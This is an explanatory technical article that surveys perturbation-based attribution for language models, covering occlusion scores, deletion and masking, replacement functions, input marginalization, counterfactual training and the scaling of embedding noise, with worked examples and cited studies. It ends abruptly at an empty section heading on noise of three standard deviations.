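# Keeping text inputs in distribution when explaining language models by perturbation

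## Explaining a prediction by disturbing its input

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model used to reach its output. An investigator changes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. For a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) described an early general version, in which the investigator erases a word, a phrase or even a single dimension of a word's vector, then compares the model's decisions before and after. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists perturbing the text and monitoring the output among the important ways to explain a language model.

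This method disturbs a word in the input and observes how the output changes, as in an ordinary experiment. However, a language model learns from normal text, and the disturbed sentence may no longer be normal. The output may then change because the input is strange, regardless of what the word contributed. One proposed solution is to add a limited amount of random noise to the word's numerical representation.

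### Tokens, embeddings and the occlusion score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or numbers. The first layer is usually a lookup table that replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*, d is 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Every later layer works on these numbers rather than on the word's spelling. Finally, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

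One example prompt in *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) is "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "basketball". The paper introduces the bounded-noise method explained in a later section. Suppose each of the seven words is one token (real models may split "LeBron" in two) and the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.80. An attribution method returns seven attribution scores, one per token, each meant to measure how much that token contributed to the 0.80.

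The simplest such score is the occlusion score. For an input X with tokens x₀, x₁ and so on, and an output token y, it is

$$s_i = p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid X \setminus x_i),$$

the probability of the output given the full input, minus its probability once token i is gone. With invented numbers: delete "LeBron" and "basketball" drops to 0.45, so "LeBron" scores 0.35. Delete "sport" and it drops to 0.62, a score of 0.18. "James" scores 0.10 and "the" 0.01. Deleting "professionally" happens to raise the probability to 0.83, so that word gets −0.03, meaning that its presence slightly hurt the prediction.

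*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies a contrastive version to next-word prediction. This version subtracts the drop for an alternative such as "football" from the drop for "basketball". This separates words that favour "basketball" in particular from words like "sport", which make every sport more likely.

The word "without" in the formula can mean different things. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context* removes the token. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses the same subtraction but sets the token to zero, so the two scores may differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method has to make some assumption, and that what a feature's absence means is one of the most consequential. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four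 tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of method can therefore easily change which word ranks highest.

### Checking whether the scores are any good

Human opinion is a poor way to decide between two methods that disagree about "sport", because people may find an explanation agreeable even if it doesn't pick out the words the model relied on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, calls explanations plausible if people find them agreeable and faithful if they pick out the words the model relied on. It tested both attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that govern how much one token draws on another, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of the input. On movie reviews, attention weights matched the words human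 annotators had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on a test of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129).

That test was comprehensiveness, and it has a partner called sufficiency. Let r be the set of top-scored tokens, and let m(·) be the model's probability for its original output. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(X) - m(X \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(X) - m(r).$$

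Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the top-scored tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those tokens are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the running example, the top two tokens are "LeBron" and "sport", and the model's original confidence in "basketball" is 0.80. Suppose it falls to 0.20 without those tokens and to 0.65 on the input "LeBron sport" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. These are reasonably good scores, whereas badly chosen tokens, such as "the" and "of", might give a comprehensiveness of about 0.03 and a sufficiency of about 0.75. Either measure can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the reduced input.

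Published scores depend on how many tokens count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent). They also report a random ordering for comparison. On the movie reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, which makes 0.187 look better than it does alone. The sign of sufficiency also varies between papers. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the difference so that higher is better.

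Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate a set of scores by deleting tokens, which is somewhat circular when deletion also produced the scores. Like the inputs used for occlusion, "LeBron sport" is not a normal prompt, so any distortion from deletion can affect the evaluation as well as the scores.

### Why a small disturbance is easy for images and hard for words

Attribution by perturbation is common in computer vision, where keeping inputs in distribution is less of a problem. Changing pixels' brightness by one or two per cent gives other valid brightness values, so the result is a photograph with faint noise, which cameras produce all the time. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues give this as the reason that perturbation works better on images than on text.

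A word such as "sport" cannot be changed by one per cent. Its neighbours in meaning, "game", "sports" and "athletics", are different words, each with its own effect on the sentence. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain this mathematically in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. A discrete word is a one-hot vector, as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are exactly √2 apart, so even the smallest possible change replaces the word. Miyato and colleagues therefore perturbed the embeddings, where small steps are possible, although the perturbed embedding "does not map to any word". This mattered little to them because they wanted the perturbations only as a training aid.

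The same asymmetry appears in current practice. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests attributions for models that take both a picture and a question. It blurs selected image regions, which leaves some of their content, but replaces selected question tokens with a padding token, which removes them entirely.

GPT-J, an open language model, has 50,257 tokens, each a point in 4,096 dimensions at a distance of about 2 from the origin, according to the forum post *Mapping the semantic void*. Nearly all of the space between these points corresponds to no token. In *NEFTune*, a method that adds noise to embeddings during fine-tuning, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether noise ever moves a token's embedding closer to a different token. They added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training texts and looked up the nearest real token to each noised embedding. No token changed, even at the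 largest noise setting they used in training. When they added noise to every token in the vocabulary separately, at most 0.4 per cent ended up nearest to a different token, even at high noise.

If the word nearest to the noised vector for "sport" is still "sport", that is only weak evidence that the noise was small. Noise moves the vector closer to "game" than to "sport" only if the part of the noise pointing towards "game" exceeds half the distance between the two words. In 4,096 dimensions, the part of a random vector that points in any given direction is typically about 1/64 of its length (64 is the square root of 4,096). Noise several times longer than the distance between two words will therefore usually leave the original word as the nearest one, even though the noised vector is far from every word.

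### Three meanings of "in distribution"

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. For text, this can mean at least three different things, and people tend to switch between these meanings when they argue about bounded noise.

- **(a) Plausible text.** The token sequence is something a person might have written.
- **(b) Real embeddings.** Each input vector is the embedding of an actual token.
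- **(c) Ordinary computation.** Inside the model, the calculation runs as it does on normal text.

| What happens to "sport" | (a) Plausible text | (b) Real embeddings | (c) Ordinary computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | yes | yes | yes |
| Replaced by "game" | yes | yes | presumably |
| Deleted | no | yes | uncertain |
| Embedding set to zero | undefined | no | uncertain |
| Noise added to embedding | undefined | no | uncertain |

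The last row holds because a vocabulary is a finite set of points. Gaussian noise of any scale k spreads its probability smoothly over the whole space, so the chance of landing exactly on one of those points is zero. A noised embedding therefore always fails (b), even if the size of the noise is limited. If the title claim of *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) is correct, there is also no smooth surface of valid embeddings along which the noise could move.

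Condition (a) does not apply when noise is added to a token's vector, because plausibility is defined for sequences of tokens and the result is no longer one. One could round the noised vector to the nearest token and judge the resulting text, but this nearly always returns the original sentence, and the model itself does not round the vector.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues write that bounded perturbations keep inputs in distribution. By elimination, this claim can only be about (c), ordinary computation.

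The claim could still be true. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common techniques for overwriting a model's internal vectors push them away from their natural distribution, and they separated harmless cases from pernicious ones. The clearest harmless case is a change that the next layer cancels. If that layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. In the pernicious case, the unnatural vector activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. Random noise on an embedding will not cancel exactly, but later layers might damp most of it.

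Experiments on GPT-J suggest that the damping occurs but is limited. *Mapping the semantic void III*, a sequel to the earlier post, took ten common words, added random vectors of lengths from 0.1 to 4.6 to each embedding, and prompted the model for a definition. The definitions got worse as the noise grew, but traces of the right meaning survived beyond a length of 4.6, more than twice the length of a typical embedding. The post then rescaled each noised vector so that it stayed as far from the centre of the token cloud as the original word. With this change, almost nothing of the definition remained once the vector was more than 1 away from the word. This was an informal test on one older model, but it suggests that the effect of noise depends on more than its length.

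Checking that the model still gives the same answer may not be enough to establish (c). *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added Gaussian noise to the layer outputs for one of two sentences in a prompt and had eight models pick the noised sentence. All eight reached at least about 80 per cent accuracy at some noise level, and most reached 100. Every model also had a range of noise levels at which the noise affected its choice while it still answered at least 95 per cent of easy comprehension questions correctly. The noise therefore had a detectable effect on the computation that the easy answers did not reveal. The result does not transfer directly to noise in the input embeddings, because the experiment added noise to the layers, although noising only the first third of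 the layers worked slightly better than noising all of them.

Measuring distance, the other obvious check, works no better. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on all of their test prompts, and then altered internal vectors to produce a chosen answer. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successes depended on them. Distance to the nearest natural vector did not reliably identify those cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task. The scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-pathway successes on the pronoun task tended to be closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones were. The problem appears rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on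 units working outside their normal range. A method that confused the two this rarely would still be usable, but a small distance from a real embedding does not guarantee that the model is computing its answer in the ordinary way.

The disturbance must therefore be of a kind and size that gives scores a reader can trust. Deletion offers no choice of size, and *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that standard perturbation methods probe models with broken text. The amount of noise, by contrast, can be adjusted. Very little noise leaves "basketball" near 0.80 whichever word receives it, so the seven scores are too close together to rank. Too much noise damages the input as badly as deletion does, perhaps more. A useful amount has to lie between these extremes, and nothing so far guarantees that the same amount suits every model or every prompt.

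## What goes wrong when tokens are deleted, masked or replaced

An occlusion score mixes two effects: the loss of the information that the token carried, and the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed with photographs how large the second effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labels 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant average value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the classifier, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent on such photographs. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the necessary information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the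 altered photographs were unlike its training data.

The same confusion can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information about the answer, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Removing the top-ranked inputs quickly ruined the existing model's accuracy, which would normally be taken as evidence that the ranking was good. When the model was retrained without the removed inputs, accuracy held steady until all the useless ones, 75 per cent of the total, were gone.

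Remove-and-retrain tries to keep modified inputs in distribution by training a new model after every removal. By this test, several popular methods for explaining image classifiers did no better than a random ranking. The procedure takes a lot of computation (the original study trained five classifiers on each of 540 modified datasets), and hardly anyone would have the computing resources to use it on a large language model. It also evaluates a different model from the one that produced the explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation, and that these biases may take another form in text.

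Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to this way of stating the problem. They argue that for a single trained model the cause is unambiguous, because replacing part of the input changed the output. The figure of 63.53 per cent comes from other models with other training data. In the basketball example, deleting "sport" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.62. Another model, trained on incomplete sentences, might have dropped only to 0.75, but 0.62 is still correct for this model.

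The objection is correct, but it only justifies treating the score as a record of what happens when a word is removed, and most people want the score to reflect more than that.

### What a model does with a token it has never seen

Hase and colleagues have their own, stronger argument against unfamiliar inputs. People expect an attribution score to reflect how the model learned from its training data to treat a word as evidence. An explanation that conveys anything else is "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the output depends heavily on things the score was not meant to measure, such as the random seed and the designer's choice of training settings.

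One example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. It is a version of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in words hidden behind a special MASK token, trained further on a sentiment dictionary. To explain a judgement, the word is replaced with MASK. Since the input is only one word long, every explanation compares the word with a lone MASK, which the classifier never saw when it was trained on the dictionary.

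Suppose the classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives MASK 0.50. "Excellent" then scores 0.45, the difference between the two. Retraining with a different random seed could produce a classifier that gives MASK 0.90, and "excellent" would then score 0.05, even though the two classifiers may agree on every word in the dictionary.

In a longer input, the ranking can also be unreliable. All seven scores in the basketball example start from the same 0.80, so their order depends entirely on the seven disturbed probabilities, and it is arbitrary if those probabilities are arbitrary.

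Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found that models behave oddly on incomplete text. Their technique, input reduction, removes the least important word from an input, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this while the model's answer stays the same. One of their models read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

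This was typical. Reduced questions in the reading task averaged 2.27 words. People who saw them scored 31.72 on the task, against 80.58 for people who saw the full questions. Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, and people picked the reduced question only 53.7 per cent of the time.

A low importance score can still be accurate for such a model. Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that named the practice grounds of two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the explanation, because the model had ignored the word that identified the team. They also found an instability that is harder to justify. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing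 one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

In these cases the model is too confident on broken text, which makes the scores of the removed words too low. The error can also go the other way. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally just fills unused space, lowers this to 0.890. A comma seems unlikely to carry that much sentiment, so its score is probably too high. Because the error can go in either direction, subtracting a constant won't correct it.

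One result in Feng and colleagues' paper counts against the idea that this behaviour is mostly random. They used SNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave the reduced inputs to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first 81.3 per cent of the time. With three possible answers, unrelated guesses would agree far less often. A likely reason is that SNLI's sentences contain cues that let a model guess the answer without reading both sentences. A leftover word such as "dancing" may look meaningless to a person but still carry a cue that both models learned from the data. The argument about random seeds is therefore strongest for tokens and vectors absent from the model's training, and weaker for leftover real words.

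### Five replacement functions compared

A replacement function is the rule for what takes a removed token's place. Hase and colleagues compared five of them on BERT and its variant RoBERTa. They trained each model with ten random seeds on SNLI and on SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell.

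| Replacement function | What happens to "sport" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the other tokens cannot draw on it | One of the two best |
| MASK token | MASK takes its place | One of the two best |
| Slice out | It disappears and the sequence closes up | Up to 4.72 points behind attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros | Up to 10.45 points behind MASK (BERT, SST-2) |
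| Marginalize | A language model suggests substitutes, and the final output averages over them | Often more than 10 points behind the best |

On SNLI, the better of the two leading functions beat the third-best by at most 1.61 points with BERT and by up to 5.48 points with RoBERTa.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how far an input is in distribution. The comparison is fair in that every replacement function removes the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from what replaced them. But a model can still give the right answer on very strange inputs. Input reduction keeps the model's answer fixed, so accuracy is the same on remnants like "did" as on the full questions, and by this measure the remnants would be perfectly in distribution.

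Marginalization did very badly, and this result is harder to interpret. Its substitutes are real words that suit the context, so it should produce the most plausible text of the five functions (sense (a) of "in distribution"). It may have done badly because a plausible substitute can be evidence for a different answer. If the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the review becomes negative, and the classifier should change its answer.

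If each substitute came up exactly as often as it does in real reviews, and the classifier's probabilities were accurate, averaging over many substitutes would give the best possible guess from the remaining words. The large loss of accuracy therefore suggests that the substitutes were poor, which would not be surprising with 80 per cent of the words missing. Kim and colleagues point out that BERT was trained with only part of each sentence hidden, so they stop one of their own tests after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens.

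The good result for MASK also depends on how the models were trained. Kim and colleagues had ruled out MASK in advance because a classifier never sees it while learning its task. But BERT and RoBERTa saw it constantly during pretraining, and the accuracy figures suggest that they retained much of what they learned about it. A model pretrained without MASK might do no better with it than with a zero vector.

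Accuracy is probably best treated as a rough check on sense (c), ordinary computation. Even for that purpose it can miss a lot, as Fornasiere and colleagues showed in their noise-detection experiments.

### Filling the gap with plausible words

Kim and colleagues proposed marginalization for text in the first place, under the name input marginalization. They hide one token and have BERT estimate how likely each word w in its vocabulary V is to appear in the gap. Then they run the classifier with each of these words in place and average its outputs, weighted by likelihood:

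$$p(y \mid X \setminus x_i) = \sum_{w \in V} p(y \mid X \text{ with } w \text{ at position } i)\; p_{\text{BERT}}(w \mid X \setminus x_i).$$

One candidate replacement for the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" is "a", which has a likelihood of 0.009 and leaves the classifier's output at 0.977. Another is "not", which lowers the output to 0.457 but hardly affects the average because its likelihood is only 0.002.

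The method is slow. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so a full calculation for a seven-token prompt would need over 210,000 runs of the model. To reduce the number of runs, Kim and colleagues skip every candidate with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the likelihoods of the rest.

Their results favour marginalization, though not always by much. It gave words that human annotators had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the tokens. In a second test, they replaced the top-scored words and tracked how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Marginalization scored 0.497, zeros 0.528 and an unknown-word token 0.517, where lower is better. BERT suggested the replacement words in this test, which may favour a method that also uses BERT's suggestions to calculate its scores.

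Marginalization also changes what the score means. Kim and colleagues say that their score measures what happens if other tokens stand in a token's place, rather than what happens if the token is absent. In one of their examples, a negative review, the word "bit" softens "disappointing" compared with a stronger word such as "very", so it counts against the negative prediction. Their method captured this effect, which replacement with zeros missed.

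The original word is itself one of the candidates, and this has a less obvious effect. Let q be the likelihood that the language model gives to the original word, and let r be the average probability of "basketball" over all the other candidates. Using a simple difference of probabilities (Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic version), the score is

$$0.80 - \big[\,0.80\,q + r\,(1-q)\,\big] = (1-q)(0.80 - r).$$

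If r = 0.30, replacing the word with a different one lowers the model's output by 0.50 on average. A surprising word with q = 0.1 then scores 0.45, and a predictable word with q = 0.9 scores 0.05. "LeBron" may well be predictable when the next word is "James" and the sentence is about sport. It would then get a low score because BERT can guess it, even if the model under study relies on it heavily.

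*ReAGent* (2024) extends language-model substitutes to models that generate text. It replaces tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and records how the likelihood of the model's output changes, without access to the model's weights. In tests on six models from two families, it was consistently more faithful than other common attribution methods. The choice of substitute affected speed more than faithfulness. Scores settled much sooner with RoBERTa's predictions than with random words or random words of the same part of speech, neither of which was consistently more faithful. Even with RoBERTa, the average number of steps ranged from 108 to 364 depending on the model, with standard deviations as high as 972, so some inputs must take far longer than average. As with Kim and colleagues' method, the explanation of one model depends partly on which words another model predicts.

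Replacing a token with a real word also has side effects. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. They argue that every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording.

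Their solution is to compare each targeted edit with harmless edits of about the same length. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The comparison still detected gender bias in a task where a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect. The same check would suit attribution scores. If replacing "sport" lowers the probability of "basketball" by 0.18, it would help to know how much a harmless rewording of the prompt changes that probability.

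Sarpong and Commey describe mathematically the choice of what replaces a missing feature. The replacement can be a fixed reference value, such as a zero vector, a value drawn without regard to the rest of the input, such as a random word, or a value that fits the rest of the input, such as a word suggested by BERT. The last two options lead to the same scores only if the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence never are.

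### Training on inputs with gaps

The alternative is to choose a replacement function and then train the model on inputs altered by it. Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and the correct label. They select the tokens at random, not with an attribution method, because many of these methods run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

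The training improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary test inputs by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. After the training, the choice of replacement function also mattered little. With 80 per cent of the tokens removed, the zero vector still scored 2.23 points below the attention mask, but the other differences almost vanished. Hase and colleagues left out marginalization because it was too slow. They do not claim that the training removes all influence of the random seed.

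Explanations of counterfactually trained models often look worse by the usual measures. Hase and colleagues tested a simple random search, which tries up to about 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the best. On SNLI, it found sets with an average sufficiency of −1.54 on a 100-point scale, meaning the ordinary model was slightly more confident with most of its input missing than with the full input. After counterfactual training, sufficiency was 15.38, a much worse score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness also worsened, falling from 55.78 to 31.62. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find some set of tokens that pushes the ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1. Part of a good score on an ordinary model may therefore come from its odd behaviour on such inputs.

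This also affects comparisons between attribution methods. LIME scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues designed themselves, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets of tokens and keeps any change that improves the score, and it beat LIME by up to 20.8 points. On an ordinary model, such a search probably finds some strange inputs as well as important words, and Hase and colleagues recommend using it on models that have had counterfactual training.

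Feng and colleagues had earlier taken nearly the opposite approach to gaps, fine-tuning each model to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs while still answering normal ones. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and input reduction stopped much earlier, leaving an average of 4.97 words in the reading task. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

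Feng and colleagues penalise a model for being confident when only part of the input remains, whereas Hase and colleagues reward it for still predicting the correct label. Given only the word "did", the first model should spread its probability over many answers, while the second should still try to name the Colorado Springs experiments. Their occlusion scores would therefore differ. Training on incomplete inputs can thus give a missing word a definite meaning, but the designer chooses that meaning by choosing the training objective.

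*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model on inputs with a random share of tokens masked, anywhere from none to all, and adds a way to check whether this training worked. A statistical test called MaSF gives each masked test input a p-value, which is small if the input looks out of distribution. Simes's method combines these into one p-value for the whole test set. It sorts the m values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by m, divides it by its rank, and takes the smallest result. For four inputs with p-values of 0.01, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the results are 0.04, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, so the combined value is 0.04. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so one would conclude that at least one of the four inputs is out of distribution.

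The paper runs this test separately for each attribution method, because masking the words that a method ranks highest differs from masking words at random. Masked inputs were consistently in distribution only for models fine-tuned with masking. The few exceptions had every token masked, and the paper attributes them to the test having very few fully masked examples for comparison.

This is better evidence than accuracy because the test examines the distribution directly. However, failing to find a problem doesn't prove that none exists. The test also measures similarity to the model's masked training data. Training on sentences with half their words masked makes them part of what the model learned from, but a person still wouldn't write them, so they fail sense (a) as badly as before.

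### The mask token in ordinary language models

BERT has a mask token, but most current language models generate text from left to right and were never trained to fill in hidden words, so it is less clear what masking a word means for them.

Two recent papers by overlapping teams treat replacing words with a MASK token as harmless. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) masks every possible combination of words in a question to find out which words a model uses together, and applies this to 50 open models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method on GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. Both papers acknowledge that replacing words with zeros or averages can produce out-of-distribution signals. Both then state, in nearly identical words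 and without citing a test, that a MASK token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

Qin and colleagues also list the token used as MASK in each of their models, and none is a mask token in BERT's sense. It is the unknown-word token for the smallest Llama 2 models and the Mistral models, and a reserved special token for Llama 3. For most of the Qwen models, it is a padding token that also marks the end of text, but for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, it is a padding token meant for images.

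These tokens could distort the scores in different ways. A reserved token has probably played little or no part in training, like MASK in the one-word sentiment classifier. An end-of-text marker does appear in training, but it normally separates unrelated documents. If it replaces "sport", the model may treat "LeBron James professionally plays the" as part of another text. The drop in probability would then include the effect of losing "LeBron", and "sport" would get too high a score.

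Qin and colleagues' main findings may still hold despite this. They compare the same question under two slightly different prompt formats, using the same token both times, so some of the token's peculiarities should cancel out. Their comparison of Qwen3 models of different sizes is more likely to be affected, since the 8B and 14B models use the image token and the other sizes use the end-of-text marker. Their theory also assumes that a model becomes more confident as fewer words are masked. Confidence on the Tesla question rose from 0.78 to 0.91 as words were deleted, so this assumption can fail, at least for deletion in an older model.

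Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, arguing that the effect of removing a token is meaningful only if the model has learned from inputs with tokens missing. They call this condition "validity". Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all fail to meet it on an ordinary model. Their model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens is masked and the model learns to restore them, so the mask comes to mean "no information at this position". They credit the idea to earlier work on masked fine-tuning and extend it to all of training.

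It is hard to tell how much performance one loses by choosing such a model. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, which could by itself explain the gap.

The evidence favours Madsen and colleagues. Counterfactual training improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points, which would hardly be possible if ordinary models already handled such inputs well. In the MaSF test, masked inputs were consistently in distribution only after masked fine-tuning. Both results come from models like BERT. An ordinary left-to-right model might handle some unfamiliar tokens better than expected, but researchers would have to measure this for each model and token.

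Even when a model has been properly trained on mask tokens, masking a word does not isolate how much the model relied on it. A diffusion model learns to predict masked words, so if "LeBron" is masked, it can infer the name from "James" and "sport" and still predict "basketball". As with input marginalization, a word that is easy to guess will get a low score.

Someone explaining an existing left-to-right model usually cannot retrain it. Adding noise to an embedding is attractive in that case because it requires no replacement token or second model. But it does not meet the validity condition either, because ordinary models are not trained on noised embeddings. A model fine-tuned with NEFTune would be a partial exception, and only for noise of about the size used in its training.

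## Choosing how much noise to add to an embedding

Although the amount of noise can be adjusted, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues warn that modifying an embedding can still push an input out of distribution, just as substituting a token can, so they limit the noise. It is hard to judge by eye whether a given limit is strict, because thousands of small changes add up to a large one.

### How long a noise vector is

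A standard Gaussian noise vector n is a list of d independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The vector's length, also called its L2 norm, is

$$\|n\|_2 = \sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2 + \dots + n_d^2}.$$

Each squared number averages 1, so the squared length averages d and the length is close to √d, which is 64 for Llama 3's 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 for any large d, so almost every draw for Llama 3 has a length between 62 and 66. Two draws therefore differ far more in direction than in length.

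Multiplying the vector by a noise scale k multiplies its length by k. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues prefer a limit that depends on the model's own prediction, which the next section covers, but they also test two ways to set k from the number of dimensions alone:

- **Divide by the expected L2 norm.** Here k = 1/√d, or 1/64, and the noise has a length of 1.
- **Divide by the expected maximum norm.** The maximum norm is the size of the largest single number in the vector. For large d its expected value is roughly √(2 ln d), which is 4.08 for 4,096 dimensions. The noise then has a length of 64/4.08, or about 15.7.

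The approximation in the second rule is slightly high. The largest of 4,096 such numbers is about 3.8 on average, and using that value would make the noise a little longer still.

Neither rule strictly limits the size of the noise. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues define a bounded perturbation as one whose size never exceeds some fixed ε, but both rules divide by an average. Under the first rule, about half of all draws are therefore longer than 1, though rarely by more than 2 or 3 per cent. Dividing each noise vector by its own length instead would enforce a strict limit.

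The gap between noise lengths of 1 and 15.7 matters much more. The maximum-norm rule keeps most of the individual numbers well below 1, but with 4,096 of them the noise vector is still long. The rule also gives more noise to models with more dimensions, since the length in d dimensions is √(d/(2 ln d)), or about 8.6 at 1,024 dimensions and 15.7 at 4,096. Only the L2 rule gives every model noise of the same length.

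### Comparing the noise with the embeddings

Even the L2 rule ignores the length of the embeddings. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe it as scaling the noise to the model's embedding size, but by "size" they mean the number of dimensions. Published figures for embedding lengths are scarce. *Mapping the semantic void* gives a length of about 2 for GPT-J's embeddings, which have 4,096 dimensions, so GPT-J is a convenient example, although it is not one of the six models in the *Noiser* experiments.

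| Noise scale | Typical size of each number | Length of the noise | Compared with a GPT-J embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (no scaling) | 1 | 64 | 32 times as long |
| Maximum-norm rule | 0.245 | 15.7 | Nearly 8 times as long |
| L2 rule | 0.016 | 1 | Half as long |

For GPT-J, the maximum-norm rule would add noise much larger than the embedding. This noise would be more than three times as long as the longest noise in *Mapping the semantic void III*, which had a length of 4.6 and already damaged the model's definitions badly.

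A fixed noise length means little unless it is compared with the size of the embeddings. Suppose someone multiplies every embedding in a model by ten and adds a first step that divides by ten. The new model gives the same outputs as the old one, but noise of length 1 added before that step is a tenth as large relative to the embeddings and will do much less damage. A rule that adds the same length of noise in both models therefore does not keep both equally close to their normal inputs.

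### Noise of three standard deviations

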